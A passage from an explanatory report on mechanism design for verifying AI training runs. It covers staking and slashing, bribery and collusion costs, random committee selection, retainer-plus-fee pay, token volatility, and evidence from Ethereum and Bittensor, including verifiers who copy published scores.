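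The payer could reduce the damage by slashing only as much as it needs to. In this example, a slash of about $2,110 is enough to keep the verifier honest, and the average loss falls to $12 a task. With the smallest sufficient penalty, the average loss is eC/(q − e), so better detection protects honest verifiers as well as deterring lazy ones. If the payer wrongly penalises 0.5% of honest tasks, the loss is $100 a task when it catches 1% of skipped checks, $11 when it catches 5%, and less than $1 when it catches 89%.

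Dickens and colleagues doubted that false accusations were the main reason firms avoid large bonds. An employer can rely on a large penalty if it has some way of catching shirkers that never accuses the innocent, even if it rarely works. For replay, avoiding false accusations would require honest results to match exactly. Conway and colleagues achieve this in opML with fixed-point arithmetic, which avoids rounding differences but slightly reduces accuracy, and with software that handles decimal numbers identically on every machine. But they designed opML for running models, and exact results can take much more compute during training, as Verde's tests showed.

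Conway and colleagues note that the compiler version and operating system can also change the results, so matching the chip may not be enough. The payer could therefore reserve large penalties for differences too big to come from rounding, and withhold the fee or order another replay for smaller ones.

A delay before slashing would also help if many verifiers failed at once. For example, a routine software update could change the rounding on every machine that installed it, and an automatic rule would then slash their owners' stakes before anyone found the cause.

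## Can either design withstand bribery and collusion?

A lazy verifier saves only the cost of the check it skips, $100 in the running example, but a verifier that takes a bribe to approve a faked run can gain as much as the trainer will pay. A penalty large enough to deter laziness may therefore be far too small to deter bribery. Tests of effort may not help either, because a verifier can do the computation, see that the run is fake and approve it anyway.

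### The price of a verdict

Suppose that m votes decide the verdict, and that somebody later proves a false verdict wrong with probability p. A bribed verifier then loses its fee f, the slashed part of its stake s, and the future profit W that it would have made. The trainer can buy the verdict when

G > m × p(f + s + W),

where G is the trainer's gain from acceptance, less whatever it expects to forfeit itself.

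The table shows what bribed verifiers would lose if exposure were certain, for a committee of five in which three votes decide. It allows for standby and capital costs and uses the same discount factor as before, 0.99 per task.

| Pay | Fee lost | Stake lost | Future profit lost | Total for three verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $125 fixed fee, no stake | $125 | $0 | $1,238 | $4,088 |
| $125 bonded fee | $125 | $10,000 | $0 | $30,375 |
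| 50% return on stake | $0 | $10,000 | $0 | $30,000 |

Verifiers are almost equally hard to bribe in the two staked designs, because the stake they could lose accounts for nearly all of the price of a bribe. Neither design offers them any future profit, since the pay only just covers an honest verifier's costs. The payer could make bribery more expensive by spending another $12.50 per verifier on each task. Paying this as extra profit would raise the price of three votes by $3,750, while using it to cover the capital cost of a second $10,000 stake for each verifier would raise the price by $30,000.

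*Proof of Useful Attestation* (2026), a blockchain design, combines the two deterrents by paying a higher return to participants with good records. A bribed participant loses that premium as well as its slashed stake.

But exposure is rarely certain. If the payer's only safeguard is repeating one task in 20, a bonded verifier's expected loss is $506, and it saves $100 by not checking. The trainer could then buy three votes for only about $1,200 under either staked design. Verifiers on the plain fixed fee expect to lose $68 each, less than they save, so they would approve the run without a bribe.

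The trainer in the earlier example gains $50,000 by faking a run and risks a $10,000 deposit. If the trainer could keep the gain after being caught, a payer who repeated one task in 20 would need a stake of about $332,000 from each verifier to deter the trainer. If the payer repeated half the tasks, a stake of $30,000 would be enough. For a valuable run, repeating more tasks is much cheaper than requiring very large stakes.

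This conflicts with the argument for slashing as little as possible, unless the payer takes the whole stake only for differences too big to come from rounding.

The payer can also reduce G by holding back the trainer's reward until the repeats are finished. In *STAKESURE*, Deb, Raynor and Kannan (2024) make a similar point about Ethereum, which had about $33 billion staked and $410 billion of assets on it in June 2023. They argue that the gap between the two is less alarming than it looks, because an attacker profits only if somebody acts on a false record outside the blockchain before the fraud is discovered. They also propose using slashed stakes to compensate victims.

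### Stakes in a network's own currency

Deb and colleagues show that, without slashing, verifiers' interest in protecting the value of the currency they hold isn't enough to make them refuse bribes. If enough others take the bribe, the currency collapses whatever one verifier does, so a verifier who refuses only loses the bribe. In their model, corrupting such a network costs roughly nothing. Slashing raises the cost to a third of the total stake, the share an attacker needs in the type of blockchain they study.

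Karakostas, Kiayias and Zacharias (2024), in *Blockchain Bribing Attacks and the Efficacy of Counterincentives*, find that slashing or withholding rewards can make honesty an equilibrium, but that another equilibrium remains in which everybody takes the bribe. The more an attack damages the currency, the less the attacker has to pay to sustain that second equilibrium.

Suppose a $10,000 stake is in a currency that would lose 80% of its value after a successful fraud. Even an honest verifier would be left with only $2,000, so slashing would take only that $2,000 from a bribed one. A stake in dollars, or another asset that doesn't depend on the network's reputation, would keep its full deterrent value.

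### Does higher pay make people harder to bribe?

The fixed fee relies on future profit to deter bribery, and there is some experimental evidence that well-paid people refuse more bribes. *The Influence of Wages on Public Officials' Corruptibility* (van Veldhuizen, 2012) describes an experiment in which 76 participants played 25 rounds as citizens or officials. An official could accept a bribe and then choose an option that helped the citizen but took money from a charity. Each accepted bribe carried a 0.3% risk that both players would lose all their earnings and have to leave the game. Among experienced officials, those on low pay accepted 91% of bribes and those on high pay accepted 38%.

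The risk was so small that fear of losing income probably explains only part of the difference. Van Veldhuizen suggests that well-paid officials may also feel a stronger duty to behave fairly. That sense of duty is harder to count on from an anonymous company running chips. A further test suggested that higher pay may have no effect without some monitoring, and earlier experiments had mixed results.

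### Verdicts on very expensive runs

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts estimates that the most expensive training runs cost hundreds of millions of dollars. A trainer that faked a tenth of a $300 million run would save $30 million, about a thousand times what three bonded verifiers in the running example could lose.

Checks on such a run would also cost more, and the stakes could grow in proportion. If each verifier replayed 0.1% of the run, its check would cost about $300,000. At the running example's ratio of 100 to 1, each stake would be $30 million. The expected loss of three such stakes would exceed the trainer's saving if exposure were certain, but not if the payer repeated only one task in 20.

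Getting a false result accepted may also be worth much more than the computing saved. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. A false verdict on the final run could protect the value of all the work before it. Teutsch and Reitwießner conclude that no penalty can deter every false result, because the payment system cannot measure what a false result is worth to somebody outside it.

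### Choosing verifiers at random

A trainer that picks its own verifiers may not need to bribe them, since it can offer them future business. If the network draws verifiers at random after the trainer has committed its checkpoints, the trainer has to find and bribe those selected quickly or bribe a large part of the pool in advance. Bribing half of a pool of 1,000 bonded verifiers would cost about $5 million if exposure were certain, compared with $30,375 for three known committee members.

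*PoCQ* (2026), a scheme for models that many parties train together, assigns verifiers using the hash of the previous block. Nobody can choose who audits them, but anyone can work out the assignments, so a verifier can't deny that it had the job and a briber can find out whom to approach. *DICE* (2026) keeps the assignments secret and requires at least 100 verifiers for each job. Secrecy helps only while the chosen verifiers can't, or won't, identify themselves to the trainer. If they do, the price of a successful bribe falls back to the price of three votes.

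Laboratory evidence supports changing the pairings. Abbink (1999), in *Staff Rotation*, compared fixed pairs of bribers and officials with pairs that changed at random every round. Rotation cut the average bribe offered by 43.7% and bad decisions caused by bribery by two-thirds. Fišar, Krčál and colleagues (2020), in *Committed to Reciprocate on a Bribe or Blow the Whistle*, studied officials who had committed to returning favours. Rotation didn't reduce the share of firms offering bribes, but officials accepted bribes less often and made fewer bad decisions. In Abbink's game, though, the briber had to trust the official to honour the deal. On a blockchain, a contract could make the payment automatic, so rotation might have less effect.

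The next table shows the chance that a trainer controls the verdict when verifiers are drawn at random from a large pool. The last column gives that chance when the rules let one honest verifier overturn a false approval.

| Share of the pool bought | Three of five needed | Eight of 15 needed | All five needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.8% | 0.4% | 0.03% |
| 33% | 21% | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.1% |

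A larger committee helps as long as most of the pool is honest, but ten more verifiers at $125 each add $1,250 to the cost of every run. Keeping the original five and letting a single honest verifier reopen the verdict gives more protection.

### Colluders on the committee

Zhao and colleagues calculate how much collusion weakens their flag scheme. Under this scheme, a trainer can list a faked stage as a flag and escape if at least three of the five verifiers happen to name the same kind.

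With five honest verifiers, this leaves a 1/2 chance of catching the trainer on each faked stage they check. If one verifier colludes and always repeats the trainer's label, the trainer escapes when at least two of the other four match that label by luck, and the chance of detection falls to 5/16. With two colluders, one lucky match is enough, and the chance falls to 1/8. With three colluders, it is zero.

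To make up for this, each verifier has to check 60% more stages with one colluder and 300% more with two. In a run of 1,000 stages, that means 80 or 200 checks each instead of 50. At 200 checks each, the five verifiers together would do at least as much computing as the original run. If they each still checked only 50 stages, a trainer who faked a tenth of the run would pass about 20% of the time with one colluder and 53% with two, compared with 7.7% with none.

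### When the majority is wrong

Many voting schemes penalise anyone who disagrees with the majority. Suppose a trainer has bribed four of five verifiers, and the fifth replays a stage and correctly reports that it is fake. Under such a scheme, the fifth verifier loses its stake and the other four get paid.

A verifier that foresees this may approve the run even if nobody has offered it a bribe. If the penalty is the same for either wrong vote, the verifier does best to report whatever it thinks the majority will report, so it will expose a fraud only if it thinks the others are more likely than not to do the same. Raising the stake increases what it could lose but doesn't change which report is best. Zhao and colleagues, in their work on comparing verifiers' reports, criticise schemes that assume the majority is right.

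Flags carry a milder form of this risk. When all five verifiers honestly check a faked stage, on average between one and two end up in the minority by chance and pay the penalty.

The remedy is to let an objective recomputation overrule the vote, as the referees in Truebit and Verde do. *VeriLLM* lets a single verifier submit a mathematical proof that an AI model's answer is wrong. A blockchain contract can check this proof regardless of what the other verifiers reported, and the network can then return the honest verifier's stake and slash the others' stakes.

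This also raises the cost of bribing verifiers to stay silent. In the running example, the trainer and the four bribed verifiers would forfeit $50,000. If $20,000 of that went to the verifier who exposed them, the trainer would have to offer each of the five verifiers more than $20,000 to keep quiet, or over $100,000 in total. The reward has to stay well below the amount forfeited, or a trainer could expose itself under another name and recover its losses. Truebit destroys part of the forfeited deposit for this reason.

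At least one verifier still has to be honest. Arun and colleagues note that if every party in Verde is dishonest, the referee will accept a wrong result. A customer that can afford to replay training occasionally could be that honest verifier, provided it can see the checkpoints and lodge an appeal.

An honest challenger also needs enough money to be heard. Arbitrum's *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* considers an attacker who pays to keep a challenger's messages off the blockchain until time runs out. In the basic model, a challenger who must record N messages within T blocks needs a budget of more than

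AN / (T − N + 1),

where A is the attacker's budget. With 60 messages and a week of about 50,000 blocks, an attacker with $10 billion can silence a challenger with less than about $12 million.

If a dispute over training needed as many messages, the challenger would need about $60 against an attacker with $50,000 and about $36,000 against one with $30 million. Cutting the appeal period to a day would raise the $36,000 to about $252,000. A short appeal period therefore favours rich trainers, even when the evidence against them is conclusive.

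### One owner with many names

Five verifiers may be one company using five names. If verifiers don't have to post a stake, extra names cost little, and the company may fill a majority of the committee without bribing anyone. It can also profit from an honest run by doing one $100 replay and collecting five $125 fees. The verdict would be correct, but the company would have done only one of the five checks the payer paid for. Giving each verifier different stages, as SEDULity does, removes this saving but doesn't stop the company from controlling the votes.

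Requiring a stake for every name makes control of the committee depend on capital instead of the number of accounts. If all stakes are equal, an owner with a fifth of the names has a 5.8% chance of a majority, as the table shows. If stakes are unequal but every name has one vote, an owner can gain votes by spreading its capital over many names with the minimum stake. *DICE* limits this by keeping the average stake to at most 1.5 times the minimum. With this limit, dishonest owners have fewer than half of the names as long as honest verifiers hold more than two-thirds of the total stake, which the scheme assumes. New names must also wait before entering the draw, so an owner can't add them in response to a particular job.

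Truebit also discourages extra names by halving the total jackpot with each additional claim. This cancels the gain from adding a second name, which could almost double a verifier's share if many verifiers split a fixed prize equally. With a $100,000 jackpot and one rival, a second name would cut a verifier's winnings from $25,000 to about $16,700.

The halving also penalises independent verifiers, and Truebit needs several of them. Teutsch and Reitwießner estimate that at least one honest verifier will check a given task more than 99% of the time if the fees support six verifiers per task, an attacker holds no more than a sixth of the deposits, and the other verifiers choose tasks at random. But if six verifiers found the same forced error, each would receive only 1/192 of the jackpot. The jackpot would have to be $19.2 million for each to receive the $100,000 that pays for a thousand $100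 checks.

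## Who takes part under each design, and do they stay?

Drawing verifiers at random protects a verdict only if the pool contains many independent ones, and the form of payment affects who joins. A verifier on a fixed fee needs suitable chips and the skill to run them. In the running example, it makes a $25 margin on each task, or $1,000 a year, and spends $500 a year on standby. That leaves it with $500, and it would break even at 20 tasks. If it also has to post $10,000, it needs to have that money, and the cost of tying it up raises the break-even point to 40 tasks.

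*FAQ*, a forum discussion of cutting Ethereum's staking rewards, lists other barriers that are harder to price: technical knowledge, upkeep, taxes and the loss of ready access to staked money.

Requiring a stake can keep people out. In their comparison of ways to buy cryptographic proofs, maryam and mike consider a lottery and a staked scheme. The lottery pays a prize to one randomly chosen supplier who delivers, and newcomers can enter at any time. The staked scheme requires suppliers to register and post collateral first. It costs the buyer less only if each supplier can post more than V/ln V, where V is the value of a delivered proof and both amounts are multiples of the cost of making one. For a proof worth 1,000 times its cost, the threshold is about 145 times the cost, or $14,500 for a $100 job. They think stakes of around $1 million would rule out a decentralised market. Their model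 leaves out the cost of capital, which would further favour the lottery. But a buyer can easily check a proof, whereas a lottery for verdicts would attract lazy verifiers unless each entry showed that the verifier had done the work.

### Why large stakes earn more

When pay is a return on stake, a verifier needs enough capital to spread its costs over. Its break-even stake is

S = (nC + F) / (y − r),

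which is $10,000 for 40 tasks at a 50% return. The table shows the yearly profit at other sizes, first if every verifier gets 40 tasks and then if the network assigns 40 tasks for every $10,000 of stake.

| Stake | Equal tasks | Tasks in proportion to stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | −$2,250 | −$250 |
| $10,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $100,000 | $40,500 | $4,500 |

With equal tasks, the gap between the stakes widens quickly. If the owners of the two larger stakes reinvest everything for two years, the $100,000 stake grows to about $214,000 and the $10,000 stake to $11,250. With proportional tasks, they grow to about $120,000 and $11,050.

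Equal tasks also encourage verifiers to merge. Ten owners with $10,000 each make no profit separately. If they pool their money under one name, they do only one set of 40 checks and can share $40,500. The payer still spends $50,000 a year but gets one verifier instead of ten.

Fixed fees also favour larger verifiers, though less strongly. If one machine can handle 400 tasks a year for the same $500 standby cost, the cost per task falls from $112.50 to $101.25. A larger verifier could therefore survive a fee cut that drove out smaller ones. The payer could protect smaller verifiers by dividing the work. Garimidi and colleagues suggest that their rule for dividing work, though weak against false names, may be good enough in practice if the suppliers are few and known, or if each must post a stake. A modest stake could therefore help keep a fee-paying market open to small verifiers, provided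 they can afford it.

### Other people's capital

Delegation lets investors put their capital behind a verifier in exchange for part of the return. This helps skilled people who have little money, but it weakens the penalty for skipping checks. Suppose a verifier posts $1,000 and delegators add $9,000. If the payer slashes the whole stake, the verifier loses only its $1,000 and its future commission. Ignoring the commission, the payer has to catch 10% of skipped checks to deter skipping, instead of the 1% that would be enough if the verifier had posted all $10,000 itself.

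Delegators could try to pick honest verifiers, but they can see the returns more easily than the checks. If $10,000 of capital earns a 50% annual return, an honest verifier has $500 left to pay delegators (a 5% return), while a lazy one has up to $4,500 (45%). Capital will flow to the lazy verifier unless the expected slashing is large enough to cancel the difference.

Delegators may also expect to escape the losses. *EIP-8363* (pintail, de Tychey and colleagues, 2026), a proposal to change Ethereum's rewards, argues that a very large operator could become too big to fail. If a fault put a large share of all ether (Ethereum's currency) at risk, the owners of that ether might be powerful enough to get the loss reversed. Delegators who expected this would stop demanding extra pay for the risk, which would make the largest operators the cheapest to use.

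Convenience also concentrates stake. Solana Compass reports that an exchange-traded fund run by the asset manager Bitwise holds 9.33 million SOL, the currency of the Solana blockchain. The fund stakes about 96% of this through a single validator (a staked participant in the network). Investors who buy shares in the fund add to that validator's stake without having to judge its work.

A payer could require verifiers to post some of their own money and slash it before any delegated money. If the payer catches 5% of skipped checks and pays no fee that it could withhold, the verifier has to post at least $2,000 of its own, and no amount of delegated money can replace that.

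### When more stake arrives

With a fixed reward pool, newcomers also reduce everyone's return. Suppose ten verifiers with $10,000 each share $50,000 a year and 400 tasks, which gives them the usual 50% return. If an investor then joins with $100,000, the return falls to 25%. If the eleven verifiers share the tasks equally, each original verifier loses about $2,100 a year and the investor makes about $15,900. The small verifiers would leave, even though the payer is spending as much as before.

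If the network assigns tasks according to stake, all eleven lose $500, so the investor has no reason to join. The network can therefore limit this kind of crowding out by requiring those who stake more to do more work.

Under a fixed fee, new verifiers reduce the number of tasks each verifier gets, but not the fee per task. At a margin of $25 per task, 400 tasks a year produce $10,000. That covers the standby costs of 20 verifiers, or the standby and capital costs of ten with $10,000 stakes. A payer who wants a larger pool has to offer a higher fee or accept smaller stakes.

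Many networks fund the return by creating new tokens, which makes it look larger than it is. The Block's *Ethereum, Solana and Avalanche get busier and cheaper* notes that holders who don't stake risk dilution. If verifiers stake half of a network's tokens and receive a 50% return in new ones, the supply grows by 25%. If the total value of the tokens stays the same, each token loses a fifth of its value, and a $10,000 stake plus its reward is worth $12,000 instead of $15,000. The $2,000 gain doesn't cover the $4,500 cost of checks and standby. If verifiers staked every token, the new tokens would transfer no value to them.

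At the end of September 2026, Solana's holders had staked 69% of the supply at a yield of 5.99%, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum Validators Hold Record 43.8 Million Ether as Yield Falls* (2026). If new tokens funded the whole yield, the supply would grow by 4.1% a year, and a staker's share of it would grow by only 1.8%. Taxes can eliminate that gain. pintail and colleagues note that individuals in most countries pay income tax on the full yield, while large operators and some funds can avoid or defer it. At a 40% tax rate, a Solana staker would keep a yield of 3.6%, which is less than the growth in supply.

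### Quiet years and busy years

The payer needs verifiers to still be in the pool when there is a training run to verify. At the daily departure rates that Shang and colleagues estimated for staked providers, half the pool would leave in 46 to 138 days.

Demand for checks will also vary, because large training runs don't happen at regular intervals. The table shows profit in the running example for years with different numbers of tasks.

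| Payment | 10 tasks | 40 tasks | 80 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| $125 fixed fee, no stake | −$250 | $500 | $1,500 |
| $125 bonded fee | −$750 | $0 | $1,000 |
| 50% return, no fee | $3,000 | $0 | −$4,000 |

The verifier on the plain fixed fee earns margins of $250, $1,000 and $2,000. In the quiet year, the $250 margin doesn't cover its $500 standby cost, so it would save $250 by leaving. It might stay if it expects demand to recover and restarting would cost more than $250. Otherwise it will shut down its machine or rent the chips to somebody else, and the payer may struggle to find verifiers when demand picks up.

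The 50% return has the opposite fault. It overpays the verifier by $3,000 in the quiet year, but the verifier loses $4,000 in the busy year, which pushes an honest one to leave or skip checks. This timing is worse for the payer, who loses reliable verifiers when it has the most runs to check.

A dishonest trainer could cause a busy year on purpose. Submitting 40 extra jobs to each verifier would cost every honest verifier on a stake-based return another $4,000. eth2book's *Rewards*, a chapter of a technical guide to Ethereum, calls this kind of behaviour a discouragement attack, in which the attacker reduces other participants' income, even at some cost to itself, until they drop out.

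Fees protect verifiers from a flood of submissions by shifting the cost to whoever pays the fees. *NFT-Based Reward Mechanisms* (2026), which studies how an issuer should audit reward claims, warns that if the issuer pays for each audit, an attacker can drive up its costs by making more claims. A network can avoid this by charging whoever submits the run. A public payer that has to check every declared run would need another way to limit the number of submissions.

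### A retainer plus a fee

Neither payment works at every volume because the verifier has two kinds of cost. Checks cost $100 each, while standby and capital cost $1,000 a year regardless of the workload. A two-part payment matches them, with a yearly retainer, A, and a fee for each task. The verifier's profit is

A + nf − nC − F − rS.

If the fee equals C and the retainer equals F + rS, profit is zero for any n. In the running example, the retainer is $1,000 and the fee is $100, so the payer spends $2,000 in a year with ten tasks, $5,000 with 40 and $9,000 with 80. The ten-task year is the most expensive per task, at $200, but a 50% return would have cost $500 per task.

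The drawback is that the verifier no longer makes a profit on its work. It then loses no money if it is dismissed, because the retainer stops at the same time as the expenses it covers. Because the verifier has nothing to lose, the payer would have to catch every skipped check.

The stake therefore has to provide all the deterrence. With the full $10,000 at risk, catching 1% of skipped checks is still enough to deter skipping. If the payer catches 5%, it needs to slash $1,900. A smaller stake also reduces the retainer, which would be about $635 with the $2,700 stake that was cheapest in the earlier calculation.

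A retainer creates some new problems of its own:

- A verifier could collect it and then refuse tasks, since at a fee of $100 it gains nothing by accepting them. The payer should reduce the retainer for each refusal.
- A second name on the same machine would bring in another $1,000 for $500 of capital cost. The payer can check identities, or occasionally send tasks to every name at once with a deadline that one machine couldn't meet.
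- If the cost of a check rises to $110 and the fee doesn't, the verifier loses $400 a year at 40 tasks and $800 at 80.

Verifiers would be willing to accept work if the fee included a small margin on top of whatever covers wrongful slashing. With an $800 retainer and a $105 fee, for example, the verifier loses $150 in the quiet year, breaks even at 40 tasks and makes $200 in the busy year.

### Pay in a volatile token

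These figures assume payment in dollars. If verifiers are paid in a token, a fall in its price can make them leave even when demand is steady, because they buy chips and electricity with ordinary money. If the stake and 50% return in the running example are in a token whose price halves, the verifier's income falls to $2,500 while checks and standby still cost $4,500. The stake is then worth $5,000, so the payer has to catch 2% of skipped checks instead of 1%. A fixed fee of 125 tokens, initially worth $125, would fall to $62.50, well below the cost of a check.

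Truebit's designers worried that such losses could lead to further losses. *Bootstrapping a stable computation token* describes a "jackpot spiral" in a system that pays verifiers from a limited reserve of its own tokens. If the token's price falls, the reserve can no longer fund checks on large computations. Applications that need those computations stop working, demand for the token drops, and more computations become unaffordable.

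The proposed solution uses two tokens. Customers pay with one, which always buys a single step of computation. Verifiers receive newly created units of the other, and each states how many it wants per step. The system pays every verifier the median of these prices, so the number of tokens paid per step can rise when their value falls. To discourage false prices, anyone may swap tokens against a verifier's stake at the price that verifier stated, minus a fee of perhaps 20%.

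Creating tokens removes the limit set by the reserve, but verifiers still need buyers for the tokens they receive. The swap fee also allows prices to be about 20% wrong. In the running example, a 20% shortfall would cut a $125 fee to $100 and remove the margin. Paying the fee and holding the stake in dollars would be simpler, if the network can do so.

### Making verifiers wait before they leave

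Truebit's token design also lets verifiers withdraw their stakes at any time, so they can escape a fall in the token's price. That conflicts with the payer's need to keep each stake until the payer has finished repeating tasks. *Optimizing Exit Queues for Proof-of-Stake Blockchains* (2024) describes a similar conflict for blockchains, where slow exits give a network more protection but make taking part less attractive. An honest participant may need its money quickly, for example to meet a margin call on another investment.

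Ethereum limits how much stake can leave at once, so the wait depends on how much others are withdrawing. Thompson (2026) reports in *Ethereum's $2B Validator Exit Queue Tests Staking Liquidity* that the exit queue grew from about 166,000 ether to 851,000 between September 29 and October 2, 2026, when the wallet provider MetaMask began withdrawing validators after a security incident. By October 5, the wait was close to 14 days. Ethereum kept running normally, but people with no connection to the incident also had to wait to leave.

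This kind of queue gives the network time to find replacements. Validators on Ethereum are expected to keep working while they wait, and they can still be slashed after they stop, until they can withdraw their money.

But delaying a verifier's exit can't make the work worth doing. Suppose the verifier on a 50% return decides to quit in the middle of the 80-task year and has to wait 60 days. About 13 more tasks will arrive in that time, and it will lose around $660 if it does them properly or make about the same amount if it skips them all. The payer should therefore test departing verifiers at least as often as the others, and pay them for each check they do while they wait.

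### Spare verifiers

Even verifiers who want to stay will sometimes be offline. If each member of a committee of five is available 95% of the time and outages are independent, all five will be available for only 77% of runs. With one spare, at least five will be available for 97% of runs, and with two spares, for 99.6%.

If the committee handles 40 runs a year, two dedicated spares would share about ten tasks. At the usual margin, each would earn $125 a year, which doesn't cover its $500 standby cost, so it would soon leave. The payer could give each spare a $1,000 annual retainer, which adds $50 to the cost of a run. Or it could rotate the work among all seven verifiers, so that each does about 29 tasks a year and earns $714 in margins. That covers standby, but not the added cost of holding a $10,000 stake. If stakes are required, the fee per task would have to rise from $125 to $135, which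 also adds $50 to the cost of a run. Rotation also keeps every machine in regular use.

Spare verifiers are useful even where one honest verifier is enough. In Mamageishvili and Felten's rollup example, the chance that nobody checks a claim is 0.1% only while every verifier is online. If the only verifier goes offline, nobody checks. If one of two goes offline unexpectedly, the chance rises to about 3%. If two of twelve do, it rises to only 0.3%.

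An outage may also be deliberate. Bahrani and colleagues point out that a network with a single supplier of proofs can't be made to accept a false one, but the supplier can stop the network by turning off its machines, and somebody might pay it to do so. With their recommended mix of one main supplier and several backups, the buyer's worst-case cost grows only with the logarithm of the harm a missing proof would do, though it also grows as the share of honest suppliers falls. They find that stakes can greatly reduce this cost, because a supplier who accepts a job and doesn't deliver loses money.

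Spare verifiers don't help if they all fail together. Five verifiers who rent chips from the same cloud company, or install the same faulty update, may all drop out at once. At least some of the spares should use different suppliers.

### Ethereum's reward rule

A payer will rarely know in advance how much it has to offer to keep enough verifiers. Ethereum adjusts its pay automatically. With N validators who each stake 32 ether, eth2book's *Issuance* gives the yearly return as

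2,940/√N per cent.

Half a million validators would each earn 4.16% a year on their stake, and the network would create about 665,000 ether a year to pay them. Quadrupling the total stake halves the rate of return and doubles the total payment.

eth2book compares this rule with two simpler ones. A constant return doesn't respond to participation. If the network sets it too low, every validator acting for profit will leave, and if it sets it too high, it will pay for more stake than it needs. A fixed pool does respond, but so sharply that validators can profit by driving others out. Suppose an operator with a third of the stake forces out half of everyone else's. Its return rises by 50% under a fixed pool and by 22% under the square-root rule.

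Ethereum also reduces a validator's reward for a vote when fewer others cast the same vote. If 10% of the validators go offline, total rewards for voting fall by 19%. An operator that attacks its rivals therefore loses income until they leave for good.

Recent figures closely match the formula. EconoTimes reports that active validators held a record 43.8 million ether at the end of September 2026, or 35.9% of the supply. At that level the formula gives a return of 2.51%, and new ether contributed 2.53 percentage points to the third quarter's yield of 2.63%. Although the yield was down from 2.81% in the previous quarter, the stake grew for the sixth quarter in a row.

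Lower pay may therefore not be enough to stop the growth of staking. pintail and colleagues calculate that the return would still be about 1.5% if people staked all the ether in existence. They proposed destroying a rising share of the rewards, so that the return from new ether would reach zero once half the supply was staked. About 33% was staked when they wrote, and at that level the proposal would eventually have cut the return from 2.6% to 1.2%. The Block's *Ethereum staking reward burn proposal EIP-8363 pulled from Hegota upgrade* (2026) reports that they withdrew the proposal from Ethereum's planned Hegota upgrade on October 1, 2026. They accepted that an upgrade was the wrong place to settle the question and promised a separate process. One objection they listed was the effect on people who run their own validators.

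Ethereum's rule suits a steady workload. Every active validator votes exactly once in each period of about six minutes, so its costs hardly depend on demand. Most of its income is also regular. In eth2book's example with 300,000 validators that perform perfectly, the average earns 1.72 ether a year, and only a tenth earn less than 1.60. Training runs are much less regular, and a return that depends on the total stake would not rise just because verifiers suddenly had twice as many checks to do.

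The rule also measures capital rather than the number of independent operators. Ethereum's validator records fell from nearly 1.1 million to about 881,000 because operators combined them, while the total stake grew. Anyone paying training verifiers cares more about how many separate firms could take a task at short notice.

It could apply the same idea to the retainer and tie the fee to the work done. For a target of ten verifiers, the annual retainer would be $1,000 × √(10/N), where N is the number available. If five of the ten left, the retainer would rise to $1,414, which would help attract replacements. If the pool grew to 20, it would fall to $707, which is less than staying ready costs, so some would leave. Verifiers would still gain by driving out competitors, but less than if they shared a fixed pool of $10,000. If five drove out the other five, each would gain $414 a year instead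 of $1,000.

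## What have working networks shown?

Bittensor is a closer guide than Ethereum to how stake-based pay might suit verifiers of training, because it pays a return on stake for judging AI work, while Ethereum pays one for votes that cost very little to cast. Bittensor is a blockchain network divided into subnets, each a separate market for one kind of AI work, such as training a model or answering prompts. FalconX's *State of Bittensor* counts 128 subnets in 2026. In each subnet, contributors (miners) do the work and verifiers (validators) score it, and the network pays both in newly created tokens.

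### Stake and agreement

Bittensor pays out every 72 minutes by default. According to Bittensor's *Emissions*, the rules in force since June 2026 give 41% of a subnet's new tokens to its contributors, 41% to its verifiers and their delegators, and 18% to its owner.

A verifier needs enough stake to take part. By default, only the 128 verifiers with the most stake in a subnet may score contributors, and each needs stake equivalent to about 1,000 TAO, the network's main currency. Bittensor's *Validating* says a competitive return requires about 20,000 TAO, or roughly a thousandth of all the TAO that will ever exist. Delegators can supply part of a verifier's stake.

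Pay then depends on the size of the stake and on how closely the verifier's scores match everyone else's. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, updated in August 2026, sets out the calculation. For each contributor, the network finds the highest score supported by verifiers with at least half the stake, and cuts any higher score to that level. Each verifier builds up a claim on the contributor's success in proportion to its own stake multiplied by its score. Verifier i's share of the verifiers' pay is

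V_i = Σ_j B_ij M_j,

where B_ij is its share of the claims on contributor j, and M_j is that contributor's share of the contributors' pay.

If all the verifiers give the same scores, each one's pay is proportional to its stake. Suppose ten verifiers have equal stakes and nine of them give two contributors 50% each. If the tenth gives them 70% and 30%, the network cuts the 70% to 50% but leaves the 30% unchanged. Once the claims have adjusted, the tenth verifier gets about 8.2% of the pay instead of 10%. It loses the same amount whether it was careless or the only one to check properly.

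Bittensor's claims are meant to reward verifiers who spot a good contributor early. But under the default settings, the network treats any score above the agreed level as equal to that level, so an early verifier gains nothing until holders of half the stake agree with it.

A verifier that checks poorly mainly risks losing income. One that falls out of the top 128 loses its pay and its accumulated claims, and the network ignores one that sends no scores for about 17 hours. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2025) describes verifiers' stakes as at risk, but Bittensor's guide for verifiers sets out no procedure for slashing them. A subnet with no valid scores still pays out in proportion to stake.

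### Who earned the rewards?

In *Bittensor Protocol*, Lui and Sun (2025) analysed 6.7 million daily records of wallets on 64 subnets, from March 2023 to February 2025. In the median subnet, the top 1% of verifier wallets held 66% of the verifiers' stake and received 69% of their rewards. The records cover 37,642 verifier wallets, or at least 588 per subnet on average, so the top 1% would typically be a handful of wallets.

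The concentration looks less extreme on the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of everyone's shares, so very small wallets hardly affect it. For verifiers' stake, the index was 0.06 in the median subnet, the same as if about 17 verifiers had equal stakes. In the most concentrated subnet it was 0.47, equivalent to about two. But one owner can have several wallets, so there may have been fewer independent verifiers than these figures suggest.

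Lui and Sun report correlations of about 0.80 to 0.95 between verifiers' stakes and their rewards, but only about 0.50 between performance and rewards. The payment formula should produce the first result. The second is weak evidence of whether verifiers checked honestly, because Lui and Sun measured a verifier's performance by its agreement with the other verifiers, so one that copied the median score perfectly would count as an excellent performer.

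Larger and older subnets were less concentrated. To spread power further, Lui and Sun propose capping the stake that counts for each wallet at the 88th percentile. An owner could get around this by splitting a large stake between several wallets, unless the network also checked who owned them.

### Verifiers who copied the scores

Bittensor publishes verifiers' scores so that anyone can see why contributors were paid. Some verifiers copied these scores instead of doing their own checks. According to Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, also updated in August 2026, many large copiers waited for the scores to appear, calculated the median weighted by stake, and submitted that as their own.

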